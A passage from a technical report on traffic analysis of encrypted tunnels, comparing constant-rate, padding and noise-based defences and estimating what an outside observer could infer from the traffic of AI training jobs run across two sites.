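The outer header can also carry information out of the tunnel. Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) uses two bits of the IP header to let routers warn of congestion without dropping packets. Routers have to read and change these bits, so IPsec can't encrypt or protect them.

If a tunnel copies the two bits from inner packets to outer ones, a malicious program on one of North's computers can use them to send messages to an observer. At two bits per packet, the 50 packets per second of a phone call could carry up to 100 bits per second. That is slow, but enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in under three seconds.

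IP-TFS gateways don't copy the ECN bits. An outer packet may contain several inner packets with different markings, so Hopps recommends that the gateway always write the value that means "ECN not supported". He also advises leaving ECN off by default. If it is on, South's gateway has to treat a packet marked for congestion as if it were lost. An observer could then slow the tunnel by changing two bits in passing packets, and neither office would lose data or have much reason to investigate. With ECN off, the gateways detect congestion only through packet loss.

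The priority marking is safe if it never changes. Hopps lets an administrator choose one value for the whole tunnel, but also lets them turn on copying the marking from inner packets. Giving dummies a low priority, so that a crowded network drops them first, would protect the real data from loss but would also show an observer which packets were real.

Ethernet has the same problem. IEEE's *MAC Privacy protection in Systems* (2020), an early draft of the privacy standard, notes that varying the priority and size of outer frames can reveal changes in the protected traffic, and gives this as a reason for allowing at most two privacy channels. The tags that divide an Ethernet network into virtual networks, perhaps one for each department, can also expose traffic patterns. Earlier versions of the MACsec standard required some encryptors to repeat the inner tag's number on the outer frame, so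 an observer could follow each department's traffic separately. The draft lets traffic for several virtual networks share one outer number if it is going to the same place.

These remedies all involve writing the same values on every packet. The network then can't prioritize urgent packets, so the gateway has to send them first.

### Changing the rate, the keys or the links

An administrator who changes a tunnel's rate to suit the traffic reveals something about that traffic to an observer, but the number of possible choices limits how much. Suppose North's administrator picks one of four rates every Monday. Each choice reveals at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so a year's 52 choices reveal at most 104 bits. An observer couldn't reconstruct phone calls from that, but could see that the two offices started exchanging far more data in March. Setting the rate a year ahead would hide the exact month,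 but not the growth from one year to the next. Sabzi and colleagues designed their system to adapt its rate to the traffic and limit what the changes reveal.

A tunnel that runs only when someone needs it reveals much more. Suppose North's gateway opens the tunnel when the first real packet arrives and closes it after ten minutes without any. The nine o'clock backup finishes at 09:00:08. If there is no phone call that morning, the tunnel closes at 09:10:08 and reopens at 09:15:00 for the next backup. The observer would know to within a second when each backup started and finished. To prevent this, the tunnel has to stay on, or at least run at fixed hours. If it runs only during the day, traffic at night has to wait until morning or travel unprotected.

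Parallel links can also reveal real traffic. If an organisation turns on a second link only when the first is full, the observer learns when the first link fills up. The IEEE draft gives each link in a group its own padding and recommends privacy channels to hide how traffic moves between the links.

An observer can also see key changes in the outer header. These are harmless if they happen at fixed times, as on military circuits, or after a fixed number of outer packets. Some gateways can also change keys after a certain amount of data, and if a gateway counts only real data, the time between changes reveals how much real data it has sent. With a limit of 100 gigabytes, North would change keys about every eight days at 13 gigabytes a day, and sooner in a busy week.

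IP-TFS also doesn't let a gateway send the first part of an inner packet under the old keys and the rest under the new ones. If the gateway waits for a large inner packet to finish before changing keys, the new keys appear slightly late, but only when there is real traffic. To change keys on schedule, the gateway can hold back any packet that won't fit before the change and fill the last slots with padding.

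On Ethernet, a device may also change the address it uses in outer frames. The IEEE draft requires the timing of these changes to be unrelated to the traffic.

### Provoking a response

An observer can also send their own packets to the gateway. Fu, Graham and colleagues tested this in *Active Traffic Analysis Attacks and Countermeasures*, on a gateway that left random gaps between packets, with a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds. The observer sent it pings, short messages that ask a computer to reply, and measured how long the replies took. The gateway dealt with the office's packets first, so its replies were slower and more varied when the office was busy. After about 800 pings, the observer could tell 10 real packets per second from 40 every time. With other traffic filling about 30% of the link, the detection rate was still around 80%.

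Here even the average reply time revealed the real traffic, because a late reply isn't followed by an early one that cancels it out. Randomizing the gaps between the tunnel's packets made no difference, since the observer wasn't looking at those packets.

Fu and colleagues suggest turning ping off or delaying each reply by a random amount. In their test, delays with a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds brought detection back to about 50%. But an observer can average out random delays by sending enough pings. If real traffic makes replies 10 microseconds slower on average, about 1.4 million pings, or four hours at 100 pings per second, would separate the two rates 98% of the time. Waiting a fixed time before each reply, longer than the gateway ever needs, would be safer. Mehta and colleagues do something similar with their system's responses. Even with ping off, a gateway still has to answer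 other messages, such as requests to negotiate keys.

Some observers need neither access to the link nor a reply from the gateway. Mehta and colleagues ran two virtual machines on one server, as if renting them out. One streamed videos while the other sent a steady flow of small packets to a third computer. Both shared a 1-gigabit port, so the video traffic delayed the small packets. A classifier used only those delays to try to identify which of ten videos was playing. The reported accuracy is 96.4%, but precision and recall were both 81.8%. These figures are consistent if the classifier named the right video about 82% of the time and the accuracy figure also counts the videos it correctly ruled out. That is still far better than the 10% expected from guessing.

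A constant-rate tunnel defeats this attack if it always takes up the same share of the port. If the equipment saves bandwidth by giving the tunnel's unused slots to other customers, their packets move faster whenever the tunnel has no real data, and the attack still works.

Interference can also spread from one link to the next. If North's traffic reaches South through a central site that forwards each packet on arrival, an observer can delay packets on the first link and look for the same gap on the second. The central site can prevent this by sending on its own schedule and filling gaps with its own dummies. That is harder in an anonymity network, where a relay can't easily make dummies that later relays will accept. *TARANET* solves this by having the sender include dummies that a chosen relay can split in two, giving the relay a spare packet to fill a gap.

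Finally, an observer can disrupt the link and watch how the people who run it respond. Dropping one packet in ten for a minute would probably trip a fixed-rate tunnel's circuit breaker and shut the tunnel down. The observer can then judge how urgently the offices need the connection by whether someone repairs it within minutes on a Sunday night, or whether a burst of traffic appears on another line. An automatic restart after a fixed delay, and a backup link that already runs at a constant rate, would hide that urgency. But the observer could shut the tunnel down again after each restart, until the offices had to choose between sending their traffic unprotected and not sending it at all.

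## Can a link be protected with less than a constant rate?

Researchers have designed many schemes that use less bandwidth than a constant rate, mostly to hide which website or video someone is viewing. Each saves bandwidth by leaving part of the real traffic pattern visible, so its protection depends on how much an observer can learn from that part.

### A constant rate for the length of a transfer

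In *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (2012), Dyer, Coull and colleagues tested nine low-overhead defences, including padding every packet to full size, and found that none of them worked. Even against the most effective one, a classifier using only the total bytes in each direction could distinguish between two websites 98% of the time and pick the right site out of 128 in 41% of cases.

Dyer and colleagues then tried a higher-overhead scheme, BuFLO, which sends packets of one size at fixed intervals for a set minimum time, or until the page has loaded if that takes longer. All pages that load within the minimum time look the same, but an observer can tell the length of a longer one to within one packet. When the minimum was too short to hide total time and volume, a classifier still identified 27% of visits among 128 sites. The team calculated that BuFLO could reduce this to 5%, but with more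 than 400% extra bandwidth.

Tamaraw, a successor to BuFLO, sends at a different constant rate in each direction and rounds up the length of each transfer. Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues presented it in *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2014). When the real data runs out, Tamaraw keeps sending dummies until the number of packets is a multiple of a chosen number, $L$. With $L = 10{,}000$, transfers of 91,000 and 97,300 packets both become 100,000, so an observer can't tell them apart. *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015) describes a variant called CS-BuFLO, which can round up to a power of two instead.

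The table compares these rules for transfers of up to about a million packets.

| Rule | Possible lengths | Most that one length can reveal | Dummies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | none |
| Multiple of 10,000 | 100 | 6.6 bits | up to 9,999 packets |
| Power of two | 21 | 4.4 bits | up to almost 100% |

Rounding up to a multiple of 10,000 packets adds a lot of padding to small transfers. A 100-packet message grows to 10,000 packets, while rounding up to a power of two makes it only 128. But powers of two add a lot of padding to large transfers that slightly exceed one of them. For example, 530,000 packets become 1,048,576.

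Cai and colleagues measured security against an ideal attacker, who can tell two sites apart unless they produce exactly the same record. Suppose there are $n$ equally likely sites, and each always produces the same record. If there are $m$ different records, the ideal attacker is right with probability

$$\frac{m}{n},$$

because for each record they can name only one site. Among 800 sites, with 199% extra bandwidth, the limit was 41.5% for BuFLO and 3.4% for Tamaraw. By this formula, 3.4% corresponds to about 27 different records. A costlier setting with 687% extra bandwidth lowered the limit to 0.4%, or about three records.

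More recent tests found similar overhead. In *Lightening the Load*, Khajavi and Wang (2025) ran Tamaraw on recorded visits to 95 websites. Raising $L$ from 100 to 1,000 increased the extra bandwidth from 158% to 258% and the extra loading time from 83% to 199%. Their own version starts every page at the same conservative rate, uses the first packets to guess which group the page belongs to, and then switches to a rate that suits that group.

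The reported savings reach 99 percentage points, but this figure adds together 35 points of bandwidth and 64 points of loading time. It also comes from the setting with the smallest groups, which limits the attacker least. The new version saves almost nothing on pages it had not trained on. With loading times at most 10% longer, Tamaraw needed 279% extra bandwidth, while the new version needed 227% for pages it had trained on and 277% for others.

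None of these schemes is designed to hide when a transfer starts. The website tests assume that the attacker already knows the start time. If North's tunnel used Tamaraw, the observer would still see a backup every 15 minutes and could add up the rounded lengths to estimate how much North sends in a month.

### Patterns chosen from public information

Pacer, the cloud system that Mehta and colleagues built, chooses a sending schedule for each request using only public information. For a video service, it works as follows:

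1. The operator sorts the videos into classes using something that isn't secret, such as their resolution.
2. Software prepares one schedule for each class, with enough slots for the largest response in it.
3. When a request arrives, the server starts that class's schedule after a fixed delay.
4. The server fills each slot with video data or, if there is none ready, a dummy.

An observer learns that someone requested a video and which class the video belongs to, but not which video it is. Mehta and colleagues proved this for a mathematical model of the system. But their prototype doesn't disguise viewers' requests, and Sabzi and colleagues point out that the timing and size of a request could reveal something about the response.

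Larger classes hide more but need more padding. Mehta and colleagues sorted 1,218 YouTube videos into 19 classes of at least 64, which took about four bytes of padding for each byte of video but didn't make playback stutter. They also sorted medical web pages into three classes of at least 2,048, with 142.8% padding on average. The server could handle 14.4% fewer requests at its peak, and responses took 10 to 18 times as long because the schedule has to allow for slow responses.

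They compared this with simple rounding on the same 6,879 medical pages. Rounding sizes up to a power of two added 51% on average and left one page with a unique size. Rounding to a multiple of 100 added only 0.1% on average but left 219 pages with unique sizes. Such a small increase suggests that they rounded to 100 bytes, whereas Tamaraw rounds to 100 packets, so the comparison probably makes Tamaraw look worse than it is.

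North could use a public timetable for its backup. The gateway would send at 200 megabits per second for the first ten seconds of every 15 minutes, and at 1 megabit per second, enough for a phone call, the rest of the time. The average is 3.2 megabits per second, less than 2% of the constant-rate tunnel's rate. An observer couldn't tell whether any particular backup or call took place, only that North has reserved room for about 240 megabytes every 15 minutes.

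A large file that someone wants to send at 9:07 would have to wait or go through slowly at the lower rate. North must also be willing to reveal the timetable. If the existence of a regular backup is secret, a timetable built around the backup would reveal it.

### Adding noise to the amount sent

NetShaper (Sabzi et al., 2024) sends roughly as much data as the real traffic requires, without needing classes or a timetable, but adds random noise to the amount. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee first developed for publishing statistics from databases without exposing any one person's record.

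Let $S$ and $S'$ be two possible streams of real traffic that differ by at most $\Delta$ bytes over any window of $W$ seconds. Let $M(S)$ be the pattern that appears on the link when the real traffic is $S$. The guarantee is that for every set of patterns $R$,

$$P(M(S) \in R) \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(S') \in R) + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two streams produce every pattern equally often, and the observer can't distinguish them. A larger $\varepsilon$ lets the observer learn more. If $\varepsilon = 1$, someone who thought $S$ and $S'$ equally likely beforehand could be at most 73% sure of either one afterwards. $\delta$ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. Sabzi and colleagues set it to one in a million.

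The gateway applies the noise in four steps:

1. It puts outgoing data in a queue.
2. Every $T$ seconds, it measures the length of the queue and adds a random number from a normal distribution with an average of zero.
3. It sends the resulting number of bytes. If that is more than the queue holds, it adds dummy data. If it is less, some real data stays in the queue.
4. It discards any data that has waited longer than $W$.

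Without the last step, the guarantee could fail, because a small difference between two streams could build up in the queue until the noise no longer hid it. The link must therefore be fast enough to empty the queue within $W$, or users lose data.

To get $\varepsilon_T$ and $\delta_T$ for a single measurement, the noise needs a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_T}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta_T}}.$$

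For video, Sabzi and colleagues set $W$ to 5 seconds and $\Delta$ to 2.5 megabytes. Keeping $\varepsilon$ at 1 over four measurements then requires noise with a standard deviation of 18 megabytes, seven times the difference the noise has to hide.

The delay depends mainly on $T$, the interval between measurements. On a test network with almost no delay of its own, a 1.4-kilobyte file took about 30 milliseconds to arrive when $T$ was 10 milliseconds, and 77 milliseconds when $T$ was 100. Video segments arrived well within the five seconds they take to play. The equipment could use about 88% of a 10-gigabit line.

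Sabzi and colleagues report that NetShaper uses a thousand times less extra bandwidth than constant rate, but they sized the constant-rate link for 1,000 simultaneous viewers. NetShaper limited each burst according to how many viewers were connected, a number its design treats as public. When they hid that number by setting the limit for 1,000 viewers at all times, the overhead rose significantly, although it fell quickly as more people connected. Part of the saving therefore comes from letting an observer see how busy the service is.

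### What repetition does to the guarantee

Each measurement reveals a little more, so $\varepsilon$ grows with the length of the recording. For normal noise, a standard approximation after $N$ measurements is

$$\varepsilon \approx N\rho + 2\sqrt{N\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first three values in the table are Sabzi and colleagues' figures for video, with one measurement per second. The last two come from this formula with $\rho = 0.0035$, which closely fits the first three.

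| Length of recording | $\varepsilon$ | Most that an observer's certainty can rise from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 | 73% |
| 5 minutes | 8.92 | 99.99% |
| 1 hour | 38.8 | practically 100% |
| 1 day | about 430 | practically 100% |
| 90 days | about 28,000 | practically 100% |

These are upper limits, and a real observer may learn much less, but a regular pattern makes learning easy. Suppose the real traffic has a 2.5-megabyte burst every ten seconds. Noise of 18 megabytes easily hides one burst, but the burst occurs 8,640 times a day. An observer who lines up the ten-second periods and averages them reduces the noise to about 0.2 megabytes. Because the gateway can't send a negative amount of data, only about half of the burst shows up in the average, but that is still several times the remaining noise. A job that repeats one pattern for months, as AI training does, would give the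 observer hundreds of thousands of periods to average.

More noise would help, but the amount needed grows with the square root of the number of measurements. To keep $\varepsilon$ at 1 for a whole day, the standard deviation of the noise added each second would have to rise from 18 megabytes to 2.6 gigabytes. That is 21 gigabits per second of noise to hide traffic that averages 2 megabits per second. A constant-rate tunnel of a few megabits per second would hide the same bursts completely, if each burst could take most of the ten seconds to arrive.

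In practice, much weaker settings defeated the classifiers that Sabzi and colleagues tried. Even the better one failed at values of $\varepsilon$ up to about 1,000. They acknowledge that even an $\varepsilon$ of 200 is far too large to guarantee anything useful, so at such settings NetShaper's protection depends on nobody building a better classifier.

### Changing a few packets to confuse a classifier

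Securitas relies entirely on this kind of protection. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation*, built it for programmable switches and other network hardware. It changes some of a user's outgoing packets before they enter an encrypted tunnel to a VPN provider, in one of two ways:

- It splits a packet in two, and the website's server puts it back together.
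- It inserts a fake packet that routers beyond the VPN provider will discard after a few hops. Some of those routers send back an error message, which adds cover traffic in the other direction.

Xie and colleagues trained a neural network to select in advance which packets to change and by how much, with the aim of fooling a stand-in for the attacker's classifier while adding as little data as possible. The method needs special equipment only on the user's side.

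Securitas was tested on recorded traffic with nine classifiers and compared with other defences. One of these, ditto, by Meier and colleagues, keeps a link full with a repeating pattern of packet sizes. The table shows results for one classifier per task.

| Task | Accuracy with no defence | With Securitas | With ditto | Extra data, Securitas | Extra data, ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the website | 99.40% | 3.51% | 3.71% | 3.31% | 92.13% |
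| Identify the household device | 86.53% | 24.27% | 28.76% | 4.15% | 186.57% |
| Identify the type of application | 79.80% | 37.80% | 22.80% | 6.21% | 265.11% |

Securitas's headline accuracy reduction of "up to 95.89%" is a percentage-point drop, from 99.40% to 3.51%, for one website classifier. Its other headline figure, 42.69 times less bandwidth than earlier defences, comes from the application task, where ditto protected the traffic better.

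Xie and colleagues don't report a test in which the attacker retrains on traffic that Securitas has altered. They argue that retraining would be impractical because the attacker doesn't know the settings and would have to try a huge number of combinations. But an attacker who could collect labelled examples from the protected link wouldn't need to know the settings. The changes would also be easier to learn because they are largely the same each time.

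WTF-PAD, an older defence, inserts dummy packets in quiet moments. In Xie and colleagues' tests, website classifiers were right between 10% and 19% of the time against it. Khajavi and Wang list a stronger attack that reaches 96.6% against WTF-PAD, and another that reaches 95.9% against FRONT, also an older defence. They say that attackers consistently break defences without a proven limit by training on protected traffic. The strongest published attack on Tamaraw reaches 25.3%.

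Securitas also leaves the broad pattern almost unchanged. Adding 3% to North's backup would still leave a burst of about 100,000 packets every 15 minutes. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that Securitas doesn't protect against attacks that use bursts or averages over time. Sabzi and colleagues' video classifier is one such attack.

A test like this shows only that certain classifiers fail, whereas every classifier, including future ones, fails if the record is independent of the traffic. But a proof of protection holds only while its assumptions do. Khajavi and Wang's list includes Walkie-Talkie, which has a proven limit on attackers' success, yet one attack succeeded 93.9% of the time. The proof assumes that the whole page's traffic pattern is known in advance, and a version of the defence without that requirement loses the guarantee. A constant-rate link doesn't need this knowledge, but its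 equipment must keep to the schedule.

### Which traffic suits which scheme

Adaptive schemes make most sense for people browsing the web. A phone that sent and received at a constant 10 megabits per second would use more than 3 terabytes a month in each direction. Its owner usually wants to hide which pages they visit, and can accept that an observer sees them using the phone. Mullvad, a VPN company, offers an optional adaptive defence called DAITA in its app. According to *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses* (2026), thousands of people use it each day.

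Pacer suits services that offer a known collection of pages or videos, which the operator can sort into groups beforehand. NetShaper suits a busy gateway shared by many people, because the same noise covers everyone's traffic. It can hide something brief, such as a single page view, but not how much a whole office sends over a year.

A constant rate suits a link between a few fixed sites when the link must hide whether a job is running, how much data it moves, or how often it repeats. Such traffic can continue for months, which gives an observer time to average out noise. Sending on a timetable would hide the size of each transfer but reveal how often transfers can happen.

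## What does AI training send between sites, and what can an observer read from it?

A large AI training job repeats the same short cycle of work for weeks or months. When the job runs across two sites, each cycle usually sends a large amount of data in both directions over the link between them.

### One training step

An AI model contains a very long list of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them a little at a time. Each adjustment is one training step, in which the computers:

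1. take a batch of examples, such as several million words of text
2. run the model on the batch and measure its errors
3. work backwards through the model to calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the effect of each parameter on the error
4. change every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

Large models need thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. The simplest way to divide the training between two sites is data parallelism, in which North and South each keep a full copy of the model and process half of every batch. Their gradients differ because the examples differ, so the copies would drift apart if each site used only its own gradient. In a step called gradient synchronisation, the sites exchange gradients before changing any parameters, and both apply the average.

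The gradient has one number for each parameter, so it is about as large as the model. A site can add up the gradients from all its GPUs before sending anything, because the total is no longer than a single gradient. With $k$ sites and a standard method of exchange, each site sends

$$V = \frac{2(k-1)}{k}\,N\,b$$

bytes per step, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $b$ is the number of bytes used for each number. For two sites, $V = Nb$. A model with 340 billion parameters and two-byte numbers needs 680 gigabytes in each direction at every step. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SkeletonHunter*, give about 30 seconds as the typical length of a step on Alibaba's cloud. At that pace, the link would carry an average of 181 gigabits per second each way.

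Sites can also divide the model. In pipeline parallelism, North holds the first layers of the model and South the rest, and they exchange intermediate results. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of a single layer. In *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic*, Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues (2025) estimate that data parallelism can tolerate delays of several hundred milliseconds, pipeline parallelism tens of milliseconds, and tensor parallelism only tens of microseconds. Light covers about two kilometres of fibre in ten microseconds, so tensor parallelism has to stay within a site.

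### Other large transfers

Gradients aren't the only large files that a training organisation moves. The table gives rough sizes for the same 340-billion-parameter model.

| Transfer | Size | When | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient synchronisation | 680 GB | every step | both ways |
| Text for training, 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | once, or gradually during the run | one way |
| Saved checkpoint | about 5 TB | perhaps every hour | one way |
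| New weights for reinforcement learning | 680 GB | every step or every few steps | mostly one way |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and the table allows four bytes for each. Text is a small part of the total. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 235,000 steps. If two sites had shared that run, each would have sent 1.34 terabytes of gradients per step and 315,000 terabytes in all. The training text would take up 59 terabytes, as much as the gradients each site would send in 44 steps. Images and video would take up far more space.

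A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from which training can resume after a failure. It is several times larger than the model because it also includes the running averages that the training method keeps for each parameter. Storing checkpoints at a second site produces one-way traffic to that site.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever the best attempts had in common. One site can update the model while others generate the attempts. The updating site sends out the model's new weights (its current parameter values) and receives the attempts as text. Ten thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to only 400 megabytes, so the traffic carrying weights could be 1,700 times heavier than the traffic carrying text. Epoch AI notes that the generating computers can use weights from two to five steps earlier, which lets the organisation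 training the model spread each transfer over a longer time.

### Training jobs that already span sites

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta has trained models across several buildings since Llama 4, with jobs at the scale of 100,000 GPUs. Meta uses data parallelism between buildings, pipeline parallelism between zones of the same building, and, within each zone, the methods that need the fastest links. Traffic between buildings makes up 11.3% of the total. The 99th-percentile delay between buildings is 85 microseconds, so most packets can't have crossed more than about 17 kilometres of fibre.

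Meta saves memory by spreading the parameters over all the GPUs instead of keeping full copies. The buildings therefore communicate twice in each step, once to collect parameters and once to combine gradients. They do this layer by layer, so that the GPUs can calculate one layer while the network carries another. For a common type of model, each layer adds about

$$4H^2 + 3HF$$

numbers to each exchange, where $H$ is the width of the layer and $F$ is the width of a larger block inside it. With $H = 10{,}000$ and $F = 40{,}000$, that is 1.6 billion numbers, so a model with 100 such layers has about 160 billion parameters.

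This arrangement suits some models better than others. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, for each token, but its gradient covers all of them. Data parallelism therefore sends more as the number of experts grows. Li and colleagues tested such a model with 128 experts on 128 GPUs, with little bandwidth between two clusters. Pipeline parallelism on the long link gave a 49.4% speedup over data parallelism. With pipeline parallelism, the sites exchange smaller amounts many times per step, and the traffic no longer matches the size of the model.

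NVIDIA has tested a much longer link, training a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometres away in Ashburn, Virginia. The round trip took 21 milliseconds, yet the job ran at over 96% of its single-site speed. Each site combined its own gradients, exchanged the result with the other site, then distributed the total among its GPUs. NVIDIA also split the data exchanged into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were calculating.

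Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (November 2025) describes a permanent optical network dedicated to this kind of work, which connects the company's Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta with each other and with older AI supercomputers. The company says it added over 120,000 miles of fibre across the US in a year. Fibre miles normally count every strand, so 300 miles of cable with 400 strands would reach that figure. The network carries initial training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and Microsoft can move jobs between sites. An observer of such a link would see traffic from a changing mixture of jobs, which is harder to interpret than traffic from a single long run.

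### The rhythm of training traffic

Most published measurements of training traffic come from inside data centres. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a small image classifier on a test network produced peak traffic more than 60 times the average, even when measured over 5-millisecond intervals.

Alibaba's measurements show the same pattern in much larger jobs. Liu and colleagues recorded the throughput of each network card in a typical training job once per second for 15 minutes. Throughput rose to as much as 15 gigabits per second, then fell almost to zero until the next burst. The true peaks were higher, close to the card's full speed, but averaging over each second lowered the recorded values.

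Cloud companies study these patterns because customers don't tell them how their jobs are set up. Alibaba works out the setup using throughput as its only measurement. Its software converts each card's throughput record into frequencies and groups cards with similar rhythms, which usually do the same job in different copies of the model. It then uses small timing differences to find the order of the pipeline stages. Alibaba also knows how many GPUs the customer has rented, which narrows down the possible arrangements.

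Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, did something similar with network records from a large training platform. Each record gave the source, destination, start time, size and duration of one transfer. The method has three stages:

1. It groups GPUs that exchange data, since GPUs from different jobs don't.
2. It finds the boundaries between steps by looking for unusually long gaps between transfers.
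3. It checks the sizes of the transfers within a step. Pipeline transfers between two GPUs are all the same size, while gradient transfers vary.

The software found 19 separate jobs on 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records, and the researchers confirmed the result with the users. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly classified every connection as pipeline or data parallelism. In another test, it reconstructed a job's timing to within 0.3% of the job's own logs.

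These results are strong, but the platform operator can see which GPU sends each transfer. A tunnel between North and South hides the GPUs' addresses and mixes all the transfers. The search for long gaps might still work, because GPUs on the same job have to synchronize.

How clearly the rhythm shows on a long link depends on the link's capacity and how the job uses it. If North and South sent each 680-gigabyte gradient at full speed over an 800-gigabit link, the link would be busy for 6.8 seconds and quiet for 23.2. On a 200-gigabit link, the same gradient would take 27.2 seconds and almost fill the 30-second step. Sending chunks during the calculation, as NVIDIA does, also spreads out the traffic. But a site can't send a gradient before calculating it, so some unevenness is likely to remain unless the gateway smooths it out.

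### What an observer could infer

Suppose North and South train the 340-billion-parameter model over the 800-gigabit link, through an ordinary encrypted tunnel with no cover traffic. The table lists what an observer might learn and how good the evidence is for each item.

| Inference | What the observer would use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training is under way | similar bursts in both directions, at regular intervals, for weeks | reasoning; no direct test on a link between sites |
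| Length of a step | time between bursts | tested inside a data centre, with records for each GPU |
| How the job is divided | size and timing of transfers | tested inside data centres, with data for each GPU or network card |
| A bound on model size | bytes per step | arithmetic |
| Failures and restarts | late or missing bursts, followed by a pause | partly tested, by operators looking for faults |
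| End of the run | bursts stop and don't return | reasoning |
| Type of model | size and timing of updates | tested on small wireless devices |

The first inference matters most, but there is little direct evidence for it. The Alibaba and LLMPrism tests started with traffic that the operators already knew was training. *Routing for Large ML Models* (2025) supports the general idea, describing training traffic as highly predictable because the process repeats and estimating that one exchange can last for seconds. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference (running a finished model). This suggests that the amount of traffic is informative, but the proposal concerns limits on the connections between chips, not an outsider watching a tunnel.

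Other jobs can produce similar traffic. A company might copy databases between sites on a schedule, although these copies usually go mainly one way. Scientific simulations that run across two sites could also exchange equal amounts of data at regular intervals. An observer would be more confident that the traffic came from AI training if it continued at hundreds of gigabits per second for months, between sites already known to have many GPUs.

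The step length should be easier to find. In 30 days, North and South complete 86,400 steps of 30 seconds, so an observer has plenty of bursts to compare. The intervals between bursts will vary. *Holmes*, a study of training on tens of thousands of GPUs, found that some steps took more than twice as long as normal. A few slow steps barely affect the median interval, so an observer could use that.

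Model size requires more assumptions. The observer measures 680 gigabytes per step in each direction but doesn't know how many bytes each number takes up. With four-byte numbers, the model would have 170 billion parameters, with two-byte numbers 340 billion, and with half-byte numbers 1.36 trillion. Some methods of exchange also send each number across the link twice. If the traffic is all gradients and parameters, no number takes more than four bytes and none crosses more than twice, then

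$$N \geq \frac{V}{8} = 85 \text{ billion}.$$

There is no equally firm upper limit, because some training methods send only the most important part of the gradient. The bound also fails if the sites use pipeline parallelism, or if other traffic shares the tunnel and the observer can't separate it.

The observer can't easily work out how much computing the run has used. A common estimate is $6ND$ operations, where $D$ is the number of tokens processed. The observer can count steps by counting bursts, but can't tell how many tokens each step processed, because the gradient is the same size whatever the batch size. If North and South used batches of 63 million tokens, as Epoch AI reports for DeepSeek V3, a 30-day run would take about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. With batches a quarter of that size, the same number of steps would take a quarter as many operations.

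Failures should stand out against such a regular background. *FlowPulse* (2025) finds network faults by looking for small departures from the expected traffic pattern at each switch, and in preliminary tests it detected a single link that corrupted 1.5% of its traffic. If a failure stops the whole job, the bursts stop too. A site might then retrieve a checkpoint, which would appear as a large transfer in one direction, before the bursts resume. The bursts also stop when a run ends, so an observer would have to wait to see whether they resume. Copies of the finished model going to other sites would be another sign that the run had ended.

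An active observer who suspects that the link carries a training job could test this by interrupting it. Liu and colleagues report that on Alibaba's system, losing the connection for more than four seconds makes the exchange time out and the whole training job fail. Starting a job there usually takes a couple of minutes, but can take up to ten. If cutting the link for five seconds stopped the bursts at North and South for several minutes, the observer would have good evidence of a tightly synchronised job. But other companies can set longer time limits, and the owner would probably investigate the cut.

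### Identifying the type of model

Two experiments have tested whether an outsider can identify the type of model from encrypted traffic. Both used federated learning, in which devices such as phones or laptops train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, and each device trains it on its own data and sends back an update.

Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, connected a laptop, a MacBook and a small Nvidia computer to a server over Wi-Fi. An observer at the wireless access point recorded the size, direction and timing of each device's packets in windows of about five minutes. The researchers then tested whether a classifier could recognise two types of neural network from these records: convolutional networks (CNNs), often used for images, and recurrent networks (RNNs), used for sequences such as sensor readings.

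The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.99 for CNNs and 0.98 for RNNs when the test contained only types of model it had trained on. The score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. When the test also included unfamiliar models, the scores fell to about 0.91 and 0.88. In that harder test, using only broad statistics such as packets per second gave slightly higher scores of 0.93 and 0.92 with the better of two classifiers. This is relevant to a fast tunnel, where individual packets reveal little but changes in the overall rate may remain visible.

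However, the classifier may have told the networks apart by the size of their updates rather than by their type. The CNNs were trained on images and included several large standard designs, while the RNNs were mostly custom models for sequences.

In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) moved the experiment to a 5G network, where an outsider can't see packets. But the base station broadcasts unencrypted messages that tell each device when to send or receive and how much. The researchers collected these messages for three devices with a radio receiver, and added transformers, the type of model behind today's language models, to the test. The average F1 score was 0.93, and most errors confused CNNs with transformers. The researchers cut the recordings into five-minute windows before splitting them into training and test data. If windows from the same session ended up in both, the score is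 too high.

FLINT was much worse at recognising traffic from outside its three categories, rejecting only 11.1% of it and labelling the rest as one of the three. An observer who doesn't already know that a link carries training would therefore get many false alarms from it.

Shuvo and colleagues also tested a defence that padded every update to a fixed size of 5 or 10 megabytes. The classifier still identified 79.8% of the protected samples, although padding increased traffic by between 14% and 89%. It recognised every RNN at both sizes, presumably from the timing, which padding leaves unchanged. It recognised none of the CNNs at 5 megabytes, but 85.2% of them at 10.

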